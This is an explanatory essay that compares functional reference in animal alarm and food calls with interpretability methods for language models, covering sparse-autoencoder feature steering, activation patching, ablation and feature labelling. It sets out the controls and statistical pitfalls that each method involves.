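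A random direction is a weak control, like the background noise. To show that the "earthquakes" feature is about earthquakes, a researcher should also steer with a feature for floods and one for the house style of news agencies. If all three make a soup recipe drift into talk of emergency services and casualty figures, that talk is like the hens' approach to the loudspeaker. To support the label, the earthquake feature would have to bring out something the other two don't, such as talk of aftershocks.

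Some researchers steer by passing the activations through the SAE, changing one feature and putting the SAE's reconstruction back into the network. The reconstruction is never exact, so even a mock trial, which leaves the feature unchanged, can change the output. Researchers can avoid this by adding the feature's direction to the original activations, which keeps whatever the SAE failed to capture.

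Pseudoreplication takes a slightly different form in a network. A recording is a sample from a varied class of calls, whereas the direction of an SAE feature is exact. One direction is therefore enough to support a claim about that feature, but not about how the model represents earthquakes, because another training run might have produced a different direction. A hundred continuations of one prompt, like a hundred playbacks to one bird, are not independent replicates.

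In other respects networks are much better subjects than monkeys. Fischer and colleagues found that animals sometimes stopped responding to a playback after a single trial. A network starts each run with the same weights, and nothing carries over from the previous run. A researcher can therefore run the same text with and without the intervention, which gives every trial an exact control that is impossible with a vervet.

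Ablation can remove one feature at one word and leave everything else in place, which is harder to do with animal calls. The equivalent experiment would let monkeys see a leopard and everything else they normally would, and remove only the alarm call. Researchers have done something roughly similar with territorial birds by surgically preventing males from singing, and rivals soon moved in. But a muted bird loses all its songs for a long period, and the operation may change its behavior in other ways.

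### Patching and the dormant pathway

Steering requires the researcher to choose a strength. *Activation patching* avoids that choice by using activations from another run of the same network. For example, to find where a model represents the country in a prompt, a researcher runs it on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copies the activations at one layer from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer moves from Paris toward Rome. Patching is like playing an animal a recorded call, because the activations come from a real run, whereas steering is more like playing a synthesised one.

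Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole layer. If $h$ is the list of activations in the first run, $h'$ the list in the second, and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

$h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that this can succeed for the wrong reason. A three-neuron network, much like an example of theirs, shows how. Its input is a number $x$, its neurons have the activations $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals $x$. The first neuron tracks the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

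In a run with $x = 1$, the activations are $(1, 0, 1)$. Suppose we patch in a run with $x = 5$ along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The two runs differ by 4 in the first neuron, and the patch splits this difference equally between the first two neurons, adding 2 to each. The activations become $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the input had been 5.

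The network never uses this direction on ordinary inputs, but the direction still fully meets the usual standards because it correlates with the input and patching it changes the output as predicted. The patch took its information from the first neuron and sent it through the second, a *dormant pathway* that is otherwise inactive. Patching each neuron separately would have shown this, since neither patch changes the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found similar effects in GPT-2.

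In early 2024 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad. They argued that even a good explanation can meet it, because a direction the network uses may include some part that later layers ignore. They also attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. Patching remained in wide use after the exchange, but the three-neuron example still proves that a correlation plus a successful patch doesn't guarantee that the network normally works that way. A researcher can guard against this by splitting a direction into the part that varies across ordinary texts and the part that affects the output, and patching each separately.

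### Are the most telling features the most effective?

Researchers often choose features for steering by how closely their activations are associated with a behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether such scores identify the features that change the behaviour. They used SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on 11 tasks, including capitals, antonyms and simple arithmetic. They had about 7,000 prompts for choosing features and another 1,755 for testing them.

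Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A discovery score based on activations selected 39 features for the task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, though it altered the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

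Guo and colleagues also explain why the scores can fail, using a small example without a language model. Two neurons always have the same activation, and the later layers read only the second. A probe on the first neuron predicts the output perfectly, but steering that neuron doesn't change the output. More prompts of the same kind won't show which neuron matters, because the two never differ. They also prove a general version. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which the observed prompts never vary, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. In their tests, nearly all of the typical steering change lay outside the variation in the prompts, though each group had at most 11 prompts, which can vary in no more than ten directions out of thousands.

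To predict the effects of interventions, Guo and colleagues used the *gradient*, which is how fast the output changes as each activation changes slightly. For a change $\Delta$ to the activations $H$, the predicted effect on the output $F$ is

$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top} \nabla F(H)\big]$

that is, the change in each activation times the output's sensitivity to it, added up and averaged over prompts. One backward pass through the network gives the sensitivities for all the activations at once.

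For features selected by probe, the probe's coefficients overstated the effect of a small amount of steering by a factor of roughly 130 to 400, depending on the model. The gradient matched the effect almost exactly, as expected, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change. A harder test was to identify the feature with the largest effect when each feature was steered at a strength scaled to its highest activation on the prompts. Across the four models, the gradient identified the right feature in 16 of 28 cases, the activation-based discovery score in three and the probe coefficient in one.

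For ablations that had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe could score below 50% because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. It read only the last token, where many of the features were never active, so it often predicted no change rather than the wrong direction.

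In the experiments, the gradient still predicted the correct sign of the effect for nearly every feature steered at its natural maximum. At five times that strength, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size for most features. Steering that hard doesn't just scale up the normal response, so a striking result at high strength is poor evidence about what a feature does on ordinary text.

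This evidence shows how strongly a feature affects the model's output, which is only part of the perception criterion. Guo and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer, and a feature can change that for many reasons. The feature that suppressed "Turkish" might be about another language, minorities in Turkey or the grammar of the sentence. To choose between those labels, a researcher would have to check which other words became more or less likely when the feature was removed, and compare those changes with the ones expected under each label.

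### Planting a false memory

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, did make such predictions. They gave models prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and studied how the models stored the relationships. The activations at "Beth" might carry a tag meaning "has mother Alice", or they might carry a name and a place in the family, with no mention of Alice.

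To separate the two, Qin and colleagues ran the model on a second family, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona", and copied the activations at the first "Eve" over those at the first "Beth". If the activations held a tag, it would have been copied too, and the model should have answered that Eve's mother was Daisy. If they held a name and a place, Eve should have taken Beth's place and become Alice's daughter. The models answered that Eve was Alice's daughter. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, which Qin and colleagues had not expected, since "Beth" still appeared in the second half of the prompt. This led them to propose that the model has one slot for Beth across both statements, rather than a separate one in each.

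They also tested the idea by subtraction. If activations are the sum of a name part and a place part, subtracting a name's activations in one place from its activations in another should leave only the change of place. They computed this difference from one set of names, then added it to the activations for one person in a different family and subtracted it from those for another. The models answered as though those two people had changed places.

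Qin and colleagues also ran an experiment on the network's *keys* and *values*. A key determines which earlier token a later one retrieves information from, and the matching value is the information retrieved. They found a small set of values that seemed to link Alice's place in the family to her name, and replaced them with values from Daisy's prompt. The model still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, but now answered that Beth's mother was Daisy. These answers contradict each other, as the account had predicted, because the first depends on the values that supply Beth's name, which were left unchanged, while the second depends on the values that supply Alice's.

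These experiments meet most of the standards for a good playback. The names changed on every trial, as a field researcher would change recordings. The copied activations came from real runs, so their strength was natural, even if the combination was not. Above all, each rival account predicted a different answer, so general damage to the model could not be mistaken for success. Damage might stop the model from answering "Alice", but it would not be expected to make the model answer "Daisy" to one question without affecting its answer to the reverse question.

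Similar patterns appeared in 11 models and 14 kinds of relationship, wherever a model could do the task. The models mostly seemed to store each stated relationship separately and combine them only when asked, but in some conditions, mainly with families, the answers suggested that they had already combined some relationships while reading the prompt. The experiments had correct answers to test against, since the family tree logically determines who Eve's mother is. Most feature labels can't be tested this way, because nothing comparable determines what a model should write when someone switches on "earthquakes" in the middle of a soup recipe.

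### Adaptive to what?

With animals, evolution is supposed to fill that gap. The perception criterion requires responses that are *adaptive* to the referent. In Wilson and Evans's recordings, 217 of 695 aerial alarms followed something that wasn't a bird, such as an insect or a falling leaf. Crouching and running for cover could save a hen from a hawk but would waste her time if the thing overhead were a leaf. The response therefore favours the hawk as the referent, although judged by its causes alone, the call might just mean "something moving overhead".

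Playback researchers use their knowledge of how hawks hunt, rather than measurements of survival, to judge that hiding would help a hen. That judgement is safe enough because everyone agrees on what counts as success for a hen. A language model has a training objective instead of predators and offspring, and there are at least three possible substitutes for adaptiveness.

The most direct is to use the objective itself. Training adjusts the later layers to reduce prediction error, much as selection favours hens that respond well to alarms. A network's response to a feature then suits earthquakes if it improves predictions when earthquakes are the topic. Ablation can measure the benefit:

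$B(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}} \mid Y\,\big]$

where $L$ is the prediction error and the average covers texts in which $Y$ is present. The calculation is informative only for texts that separate rival labels. Suppose ablating the feature does a lot of harm to predictions on diaries and poems about earthquakes, and almost none on agency reports about elections. Then the later layers use the feature in a way that pays off for earthquakes and not for news style, whatever its top passages look like.

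As with any ablation, a small effect doesn't prove much. Chatbots also have more than one training objective. Developers first train them to predict text and later reward them for answers that people or automatic tests prefer, so a feature that leads to refusals may make predictions worse while earning reward. A researcher therefore has to state which objective the response is supposed to serve. Biologists face a milder version of this problem when the conditions that shaped a response differ from those an animal lives in now.

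A second approach doesn't depend on any notion of benefit. It compares the steered output with the network's normal response to text that mentions an earthquake. The researcher steers with the feature on a neutral text, then adds a sentence about an earthquake to the same text without steering, and measures how closely the two sets of next-word probabilities agree. The researcher then repeats the comparison using a sentence about a flood. If steering resembles the earthquake version more than the flood version, the result supports the label. The flood comparison is essential because a close match with the earthquake version might not be specific to earthquakes. South African vervets, for example, usually looked toward the source of both natural and recorded alarms, so their responses to the two matched quite well without favouring any particular predator.

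This second test is easy to run, and it works even if the network is bad at writing about earthquakes. But because it doesn't measure how good the writing is, it is an imperfect substitute for adaptiveness. It would count a useless habit as a suitable response if the habit normally accompanies the topic.

In the third approach, which is the usual one in published steering demonstrations, a person or another model reads the output and judges whether it fits the label. It helps if readers don't know which feature was steered and choose among several labels. But a mention of earthquakes is easy to produce and recognise, and a reader who sees one may overlook everything else that changed. When a question has a correct answer, as in the family trees, the judgement is sound because the premises determine that answer.

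The first approach comes closest to the ethologists' sense of "adaptive", because it connects the response to the process that shaped the receiver. It is also the most likely to show that an appealing label is wrong, since artificially activating a feature can make a model produce text about earthquakes even if the feature contributes nothing to the model's predictions on text about an earthquake.

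## Context: can one signal mean different things in different settings?

Playback experiments test a call with every other cue removed, but wild animals rarely hear calls that way. A monkey that hears an alarm usually also knows what it heard a minute earlier and whether its group is fighting. Several experiments suggest that monkeys use this knowledge. If so, a call too ambiguous to refer to anything on its own might still do so in the right setting.

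### Falling trees and group fights

Male putty-nosed monkeys, an African forest species, have two main loud calls, "hacks" and "pyows". In early experiments they mostly gave hacks to crowned eagles and pyows to leopards. *Female Putty-Nosed Monkeys Use Experimentally Altered Contextual Information* (Arnold and Zuberbühler, 2013) reports a much looser connection in recordings of one Nigerian male's everyday calls. Of the 41 series of hacks with a known cause, only seven were responses to eagles. Another 22 were replies to neighbouring males' hacks, eight followed falling trees or branches, three followed baboon fights, and one followed a passing duck.

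But listeners can hear most of these other causes for themselves, whereas eagles hunt silently. If we leave out the noisy causes, eight series remain, and seven of them were responses to eagles. So hacks alone indicate an eagle 17% of the time, and hacks with no audible cause indicate one 88% of the time. (The cause of seven further series was unknown. Depending on what it was, the second figure could be anywhere from 47% to 93%.)

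To find out whether listeners use this cue, Arnold and Zuberbühler tested six females. Each heard a falling tree, eagle shrieks or nothing, and 20 seconds later heard five hacks or five pyows from her group's own male. These are the median times the females spent looking in the 20 seconds after the calls began:

| Sound before the call | Looking up after hacks | Looking toward the speaker after pyows |
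|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 s | 8.5 s |
| Falling tree | 0.4 s | 4.4 s |
| Eagle shrieks | 0.9 s | 0.6 s |

All six females looked up for longer after hacks alone than after hacks that followed a falling tree. With only six animals, this is the strongest result the test can give (p = 1/64, about 0.016). The natural explanation is that the females attributed the hacks to the tree, so they had no need to search the sky.

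The females also looked up less when eagle shrieks came first. Arnold and Zuberbühler had predicted this, because a female who has just heard an eagle already knows roughly where it is. But it means that looking up is a way of searching for the cause, not just a response to thinking there is an eagle. The experiment also had no control using an irrelevant loud noise, so some of the drop could come from hearing any loud noise shortly before.

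Vervets also seem to take context into account. Male vervets in South Africa bark at ground predators, but they give similar barks in fights between groups. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, played male barks to eight adult females, once during a fight with another group and once when there was no fight. For the trials during fights, they chose females that were feeding, resting or grooming at least 30 metres from the front line. In the minute after the bark, females looked toward the loudspeaker for less time (p = 0.03) and were less vigilant (p = 0.04) during fights than when there was no fight. No female fled into a tree or bush in either setting, although that is the expected response to a ground predator.

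Deshpande and colleagues had only two recordings of high enough quality, both from the same male, who gave one bark at a predator and the other in a group fight. Each female heard the same recording in both settings, so the choice of recording can't explain why her behaviour changed. But two recordings are too few to support a claim about male barks in general. With four females per recording, the experiment also had little chance of detecting a difference between the two barks. And the noise and distraction of a fight could make a female look at the loudspeaker less, whatever she thinks the bark means.

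Relying on context can be dangerous. In 2018, during a fight between two other groups, Deshpande saw a jackal stalking a monkey that was not taking part. Monkeys at the front line saw the jackal and gave alarm calls, but the stalked monkey barely reacted and escaped up a tree only at the last moment.

In these two experiments, context mostly weakened responses. In a study of Diana monkeys published in 2000, Klaus Zuberbühler found that context changed the kind of response. Guinea fowl give alarm calls to leopards and sometimes to human poachers. According to Scarantino and Clay, Diana monkeys that heard these calls behaved as if a leopard were nearby, but those primed by a cue to expect humans behaved as if humans were nearby.

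### Making context part of the signal

Scarantino and Clay use results like these to redefine functional reference. On their definition, what refers is a signal X together with a context C. X in context C refers to Y if it meets two criteria:

- Information criterion: Xs in context C correlate with Ys.
- Response criterion: when there is no Y, presenting X in context C still reliably elicits responses that are specific to Y and adaptive in that setting.

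The first criterion is much weaker than the old production criterion, because any correlation satisfies it. The second lets researchers supply context cues in a playback, while the old perception criterion required them to leave those cues out. A call that refers to the same thing in every setting is a special case, and Scarantino and Clay think it is a rare one.

The information criterion needs a baseline, and the sensible one is how likely Y is in that context without the signal:

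$p(Y \mid X, C) \neq p(Y \mid C)$

Without this baseline, we could credit the signal with information that comes entirely from the context. Once a monkey has heard an eagle shriek, the chance of an eagle is close to 1, and hacks can hardly raise it. Scarantino and Clay make a similar point in words, requiring both the signal and the cues to be essential. The Diana monkey result needs to be checked against this baseline, because monkeys that already expect humans might behave the same way without any guinea fowl calls.

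Context can also affect how a listener should respond to a referent without changing the referent. A vervet on the ground should respond to a leopard by climbing a tree, while one already in a tree should climb higher. Scarantino and Clay call a contextual cue of this kind a *response-cue*, and one that helps determine the referent a *vehicle-cue*.

Vehicle-cues and response-cues are hard to tell apart in practice. In the putty-nosed monkey experiment, the falling tree should be a vehicle-cue, since it changes what the hacks are about. The eagle shrieks should be a response-cue, since the hacks still refer to the eagle but the monkeys no longer need to search for it. But both reduced looking up, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Scarantino and Clay cite these hacks as a case in which context determines the referent, but the time monkeys spent looking up can't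 show whether it does. The vervet result is also ambiguous. A female far from the fight may take the bark to be about the rival group, or she may not know what it is about but judge that it is unlikely to concern her.

Sometimes other evidence helps, as in the dispute over male baboons that ignore some females' screams. Wheeler and Fischer (2015), in *The blurred boundaries of functional reference*, point out that the same males who ignore one female's screams respond to another's. These males can evidently understand such screams, so Wheeler and Fischer think friendship affects what a male decides to do rather than what he takes the scream to mean. This evidence makes their reading more plausible, though they accept that others are possible.

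### Does the new definition admit everything?

Wheeler and Fischer's main objection is that every signal will meet the information criterion if a researcher divides context finely enough. Hack calls in general are a poor sign of eagles, but those given on a still morning near the river, when the male is facing east, might coincide with eagles every time, perhaps only because there were just two such cases. Wheeler and Fischer add that the response criterion excludes very little, because most definitions of communication already require responses that benefit the receiver.

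The philosopher Bar‑On (2021) points out in *How to do things with nonwords* that animals have to use context to interpret any sign, including signs that nobody sends. Raccoon tracks, for example, indicate that a raccoon recently passed the spot where they are found. If depending on context were enough to make alarm calls a step toward language, tracks would be one too.

A calculation shows how easily a search through contexts can succeed by luck. Suppose a researcher has 12 recorded alarms, nine given to eagles and three not, and looks for a description of the setting that fits exactly the three exceptions. There are 1,000 candidate descriptions, such as "overcast" or "after feeding". All are irrelevant, and each applies to a random quarter of the alarms. The chance that any one of them fits perfectly is

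$0.25^3 \times 0.75^9 \approx 0.0012$

If a researcher has 1,000 contexts to choose from, the chance that at least one fits is about 69%. The researcher may well conclude, for example, that the call means "eagle, except when it is overcast".

If the researcher had to name the cue before looking at the data, the chance of a lucky fit would be about 1 in 850. Testing on new calls also exposes the mistake. If three-quarters of new alarms are also given to eagles, always guessing "eagle" will be right 75% of the time, but adding the false overcast exception lowers that to 62.5% ($0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25$).

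These two requirements answer the objection that any signal can pass, although neither is part of the definition. The new calls should come from different settings, because a pattern that holds for one male in one valley may depend on something specific to that valley. Researchers must also decide in advance how far back the context extends. The putty-nosed females heard the tree 20 seconds before the hacks. In a study of green monkeys, researchers gave the extra cue an hour before the playback, and Deshpande and colleagues report that it had no lasting effect.

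A context can improve prediction without being part of the signal. Suppose hacks before noon predict eagles much better than hacks after noon, on new data as well as old. This could be because of when eagles hunt, with the monkeys ignoring the time of day. The time is part of what refers only if listeners respond differently to the same call when nothing but the time changes. Arnold and Zuberbühler's putty-nosed monkey experiment tested for this kind of effect with the falling tree, a cue they chose in advance from their observations of natural calls.

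Wheeler and Fischer also underestimate how strict the response criterion is. The criterion requires responses specific to the referent, and the vervets in the 2023 experiment didn't produce any. Based on that experiment, the South African male bark doesn't meet even the new definition in either setting.

### Context inside a network

Context can affect both whether a network feature is active and what it does once active. Similarly, context affects whether a monkey calls and how listeners respond.

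Anthropic's neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars suggests how the second stage could work. Suppose neuron A is active at 1 for cats and for cars, and neuron B is active at 1 for cars and for trees. Later layers can recover the cat and the car with two simple calculations, in which negative results count as zero:

$\text{cat} = \max(0,\, A - B), \qquad \text{car} = \max(0,\, A + B - 1)$

The output is "cat" when neuron A is active alone and "car" when neurons A and B are both active. A is ambiguous, and B provides the context that indicates a vehicle, much as the falling tree provides context for the hack calls. A researcher could confirm this by holding A's activity fixed and switching B on, which should change the output from "cat" to "car".

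Unlike a falling tree, which is clearly not part of a monkey's call, neuron B is a number in the same layer as neuron A. A researcher could just as well treat the combination $A - B$ as the signal, which makes the context part of the signal, and say that it always means "cat". SAEs in effect look for combinations like this. The same network can therefore be described as having a neuron whose meaning depends on context or a direction with one meaning.

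But even SAE features depend on context. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes one that stayed at zero on a list of words but became active on some of them when researchers put "Despite" in front. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that adding irrelevant or distracting context to a prompt changed more of the set of active features than adding stray punctuation or substituting a word. A label based on passages from one kind of context may therefore not hold in another.

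Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied the second stage. They used Gemma-2-2B and removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active. Each time, they recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed. Removing an SAE feature always moves the activations along the same line, so if the effect on the output points in different directions, the later layers must be responding differently in different contexts. For $n$ contexts with effects $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$, they measured agreement by the average similarity between pairs:

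$C = \dfrac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$

A value of 1 means that removing the feature changed the output in the same direction every time.

They compared two groups of features. "Value-like" features came from a test of facts about cities, such as which country Paris is in. "Pointer-like" features were active in nearly every example of tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. The counts below combine three kinds of SAE and leave out features with too little data:

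| Effect of removing the feature across contexts | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 3 | 25 |
| One direction or its opposite | 0 | 14 |
| A few distinct directions | 0 | 12 |
| Varied, but within a limited range of directions | 3 | 2,032 |
| No clear pattern | 233 | 8,549 |

(Some pointer-like features count more than once because they turned up in more than one task.)

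A signal with two or three separate meanings should have a few distinct effects, and only 12 features did. Hoang and colleagues warn that even these effects may reflect differences between prompt templates. Far more often, a feature's effect varied with no pattern they could identify. The results come from one layer of one small model and highly structured prompts, so ordinary text might give different proportions.

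The pointer-like features still affected performance. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine of them together, accuracy on a label-lookup task fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

Their explanation is that a feature can have the same role everywhere but need to produce different outputs. A feature that helps the model copy a word has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. In Scarantino and Clay's terms, the surrounding text would be a response-cue, like the tree a vervet is already sitting in. It would change the best response but not the feature's content.

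This explanation could become as permissive as the definition that Wheeler and Fischer criticised, because anyone could claim that a feature with erratic effects has one constant role that context disguises. Researchers who make this claim therefore need to predict the feature's effects in prompts they have not used before. If a feature helps with copying, for example, removing it should lower the score of whichever word the model is about to copy. If that prediction held, a single rule would explain effects that look scattered across the vocabulary.

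The effect of steering also depends on the prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) used seven types of prompt to compute steering directions from examples that do and don't show some behaviour. Depending on the prompt type, 29% to 43% of test samples moved the opposite way from what was intended. On individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. Datasets that were easy to steer with one type of prompt tended to be easy with all of them, so the failures were not just random. An average effect in the intended direction can hide many cases in which the same intervention does the reverse. To say that the direction "means something else" in those cases, a researcher would need to predict which prompts will reverse its effect.

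### Labels with exceptions

People usually qualify a label that doesn't quite fit, as in "earthquakes, except in code", but sometimes the label is wrong and no exception is needed. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested features of Llama 3.1 by changing a few words of the input at a time. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself.

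*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two more cases. It compares existing labels with narrower ones by generating new texts from each label and checking whether they activate the feature. The table shows these alongside three from Ronge and colleagues:

| Original label | What the test found | Label that fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Active on "cup of poison", inactive on "coffee" alone | Whatever follows "cup of" or "drank" |
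| Coffee | Active on "coffin" | The letters "coff" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Active on photographic exposure | The word "exposure" |
| Web development instructions | Inactive on new texts written from the label | The programming language Dart |
| Third-person singular verbs | Inactive on new texts written from the label | The word "Hates" in film titles |

The label "coff" fits the examples without exceptions, and it predicts what will happen with other words that contain those letters. The second label fits the examples too if it is changed to "coffee, except at funerals, where it means coffins". Ronge and colleagues also found that suppressing this feature made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a story about a funeral. We would expect this from the "coff" label, since the model avoided the word but could still write about the object.

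The last two labels in the table do need qualifications. The label "Hates" in film titles may have been fitted to a few odd examples. Like any qualified label, it means both that the feature is active in the stated context and that it is inactive on "Hates" elsewhere. The new texts that activated the feature support the first part, but a researcher has to test the second separately.

Some methods are designed to find such failures. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* uses hard negatives, because automatic labels tend to be too broad. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, test features that seem to track reasoning. They insert words that often accompany reasoning to see whether those words alone activate the features, and have a language model search for counterexamples. *SAGE* (2025) has a language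 model propose several explanations for a feature and refine them over repeated tests.

Repeated refinement is a sensible way to find a good label, but it also gives a language model many chances to find an exception that fits by luck, like the overcast days in the alarm example. If the same passages guide the revisions and supply the final score, the score will be too high. The final test needs passages that weren't used in the revisions, preferably from a different kind of source. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives another reason to change sources, noting that an SAE's training doesn't guarantee how its features will behave on data unlike the training data. A feature may detect a new concept accurately but cover only part of it.

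The least informative way to qualify a label is to name the dataset. The BERT neuron whose top sentences were about songs in one dataset and historical events in another could be labelled "songs on Quora, history on Wikipedia". Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish directions that track a concept within one dataset from those that track it everywhere. A label that lists datasets describes the first kind. It summarizes the sampled sentences and doesn't help predict what the neuron will do on a third dataset.

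The label "earthquakes, except in code" could be a discovery about when a feature is active, or it could only describe the passages a researcher has examined. Suppose the feature is active on nine earthquake passages and inactive on three, all of which are comments in computer programs. The three comments are probably also shorter and more technical than the rest, so at this point the exception only describes the 12 passages. To test it, the researcher can put a new sentence about an earthquake in a news report, a program comment, and a short technical note that isn't code. If the feature turns off only in the program comment, and this holds for other new sentences and programming languages, the exception is a discovery about the feature.

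The exception may still come from the SAE and not the network. A narrower feature for earthquake software may fire in those cases instead, as in feature absorption. If so, the exception could disappear in an SAE with a different dictionary, even though the network hasn't changed.

To show that the exception matters to the network, the researcher has to look at how the feature affects the output. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the", but only in mathematical writing, and it raises the probability of words such as "theorem" and "integral". The restriction makes sense because those words are likely to follow "the" in mathematics and unlikely to follow it elsewhere. Without this evidence, the restriction could look like an accident of the sample, and a longer list of passages could not explain it.

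## Inner state or outside object: arousal, urgency and emotion

Male putty-nosed monkeys give hack calls in response to many things, from eagles to falling trees. Instead of listing every cause, we could say that a male hacks whenever something startles him. This explanation fits the main rival to reference, the view that a call tracks the caller's inner state, such as how aroused it is, how urgently it needs to act, or whether it is frightened or pleased. On this view, outside events matter only because they put the caller in that state.

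The Amboseli playbacks tested only listeners, so settling this takes an experiment on callers.

### Separating the predator from the urgency

The kind of predator is usually correlated with the urgency of the danger. Hawks tend to arrive suddenly, while prey on the ground can often see a fox coming. If a species has one call for hawks and another for foxes, the calls could mean "hawk" and "fox", or they could mean "run now" and "keep watching". To find out, a researcher has to vary the predator and the urgency separately, holding one constant while changing the other.

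Chance encounters help separate urgency from predator type in California ground squirrels. The squirrels whistle at birds of prey and give a "chatter" call at predators on the ground. But Zuberbühler (2000), in *Referential labelling in Diana monkeys*, describes earlier fieldwork in which the squirrels also whistled at mammals that surprised them and chattered at distant hawks. Belding's ground squirrels trill at slow predators and whistle at fast ones, whatever the predator's species, so in both kinds of squirrel the call follows the urgency of the threat.

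Chickens suggest a third possibility, that a call depends on where the threat is. In a 1995 experiment, Evans and Marler showed males a video of a raccoon. The males responded to its position, giving ground alarms when it moved along the ground and aerial alarms when it appeared to fly overhead, even though raccoons can't fly.

A monkey's leopard alarm could therefore mean "leopard", "danger below" or "danger, but not yet close". To separate these possibilities, Zuberbühler hid a loudspeaker near groups of wild Diana monkeys in the Taï forest and played 15 seconds of leopard growls or eagle shrieks, from nearby or farther off, and from near the ground or up in the canopy. He tested 23 groups once each, at sites at least a kilometre apart, and took ten acoustic measurements from the first five alarm calls of each group's adult male.

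| What varied | The two settings | Measurements that differed significantly, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | About 25 m or 75 m | 1 |
| Height | 0–2 m or 20–35 m | 1 |
| Predator | Leopard or eagle | 7 |

The type of predator explained more of the variation than the predator's distance or height did in eight of the ten measurements. It explained 81% of the variation in one of the calls' resonance frequencies. Females have their own leopard and eagle alarms, and their calling also depended on the type of predator, with no detectable effect of its distance or height.

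Zuberbühler used only one recording of each predator, so strictly speaking the males distinguished one growl from one shriek. This limitation matters less than it would in a study of song dialects, because the females answered each recording with the alarm call they normally give to that predator.

The weak effect of distance is harder to interpret. It is evidence against the urgency explanation only if a leopard at 25 metres alarmed the monkeys more than one at 75 metres, and the experiment did not separately measure how alarmed they were. When Zuberbühler tested all ten measurements together, distance had no significant effect by itself, but with only 23 males the test could have missed a moderate one. In the same analysis, distance seemed to affect the calls differently for leopards and eagles, so the calls may also carry some information about distance.

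The results are still good evidence that Diana monkeys' alarms don't work like the squirrels' calls, since the monkeys gave the same type of alarm to nearby and distant eagles. But, as with the vervets, each alarm could express a separate kind of fear. Playing predator sounds can't rule this out, because the monkeys would feel the leopard-specific fear whenever they heard a leopard.

A call can also carry information about both an outside object and the caller's inner state. Clay, Smith and Blumstein (2012), in *Food-associated vocalizations in mammals and birds*, cite research on meerkats, whose alarm calls convey both the type of predator and the caller's emotional state. The two kinds of information appear in young meerkats' calls at different ages.

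### Food calls

Food calls are a harder case, because the caller's preferences are tied to the food. Suppose an animal calls at mealworms but not at ordinary pellets. The call might mean "mealworms", or that the caller has found something it likes. To tell which, a researcher needs two foods that the animal likes equally, or one food that it likes more at some times than at others.

In most of the species that Clay and colleagues reviewed, the evidence suggests that food calls reflect the caller's state. Few animals have separate calls for separate foods. More often, they call faster when there is more food or when they like it better. In some species the rate also varies with the caller's hunger, which can change while the food stays the same. Chimpanzees vary the sound of their grunts according to how good the food is. Toque macaques in Sri Lanka also give their food call when rain arrives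 after a dry spell and on hot, sunny days towards the end of the rainy season.

Alarms may be more specific because it helps listeners to know which predator is coming, since a monkey can't climb a tree and dive into a bush at the same time. With food, a listener can approach first and find out what there is to eat afterwards.

Clay and colleagues considered chickens the most convincing exception, partly because hens in the playbacks looked down at the ground after hearing food calls. Five years later, *Hens vary their vocal repertoire and structure* (McGrath, Dunlop and colleagues, 2017) tested whether hens give the call only for food.

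They trained 12 hens to associate sounds with outcomes. The sounds were a telephone ring, a beep, a buzz and a car horn. Each lasted five seconds and signalled mealworms, normal food, a tray of soil and sand for dustbathing, or nothing. Hens clean their feathers by dustbathing and are strongly motivated to do it. The team rotated the pairings among four groups of three hens, so no sound meant the same thing to every bird. After the sound, the team recorded the hen's calls for 15 seconds while she waited for a door to unlock and let her through to the reward. In a fifth condition, they recorded her for 15 seconds with no sound and no reward.

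Each hen went through all five conditions on each of five days, making 300 trials in total. The team sorted 546 calls into eight types by ear and by spectrogram, then checked the sorting with classification programs. One program matched the team's sorting for about 69% of all calls and 80% of the food calls.

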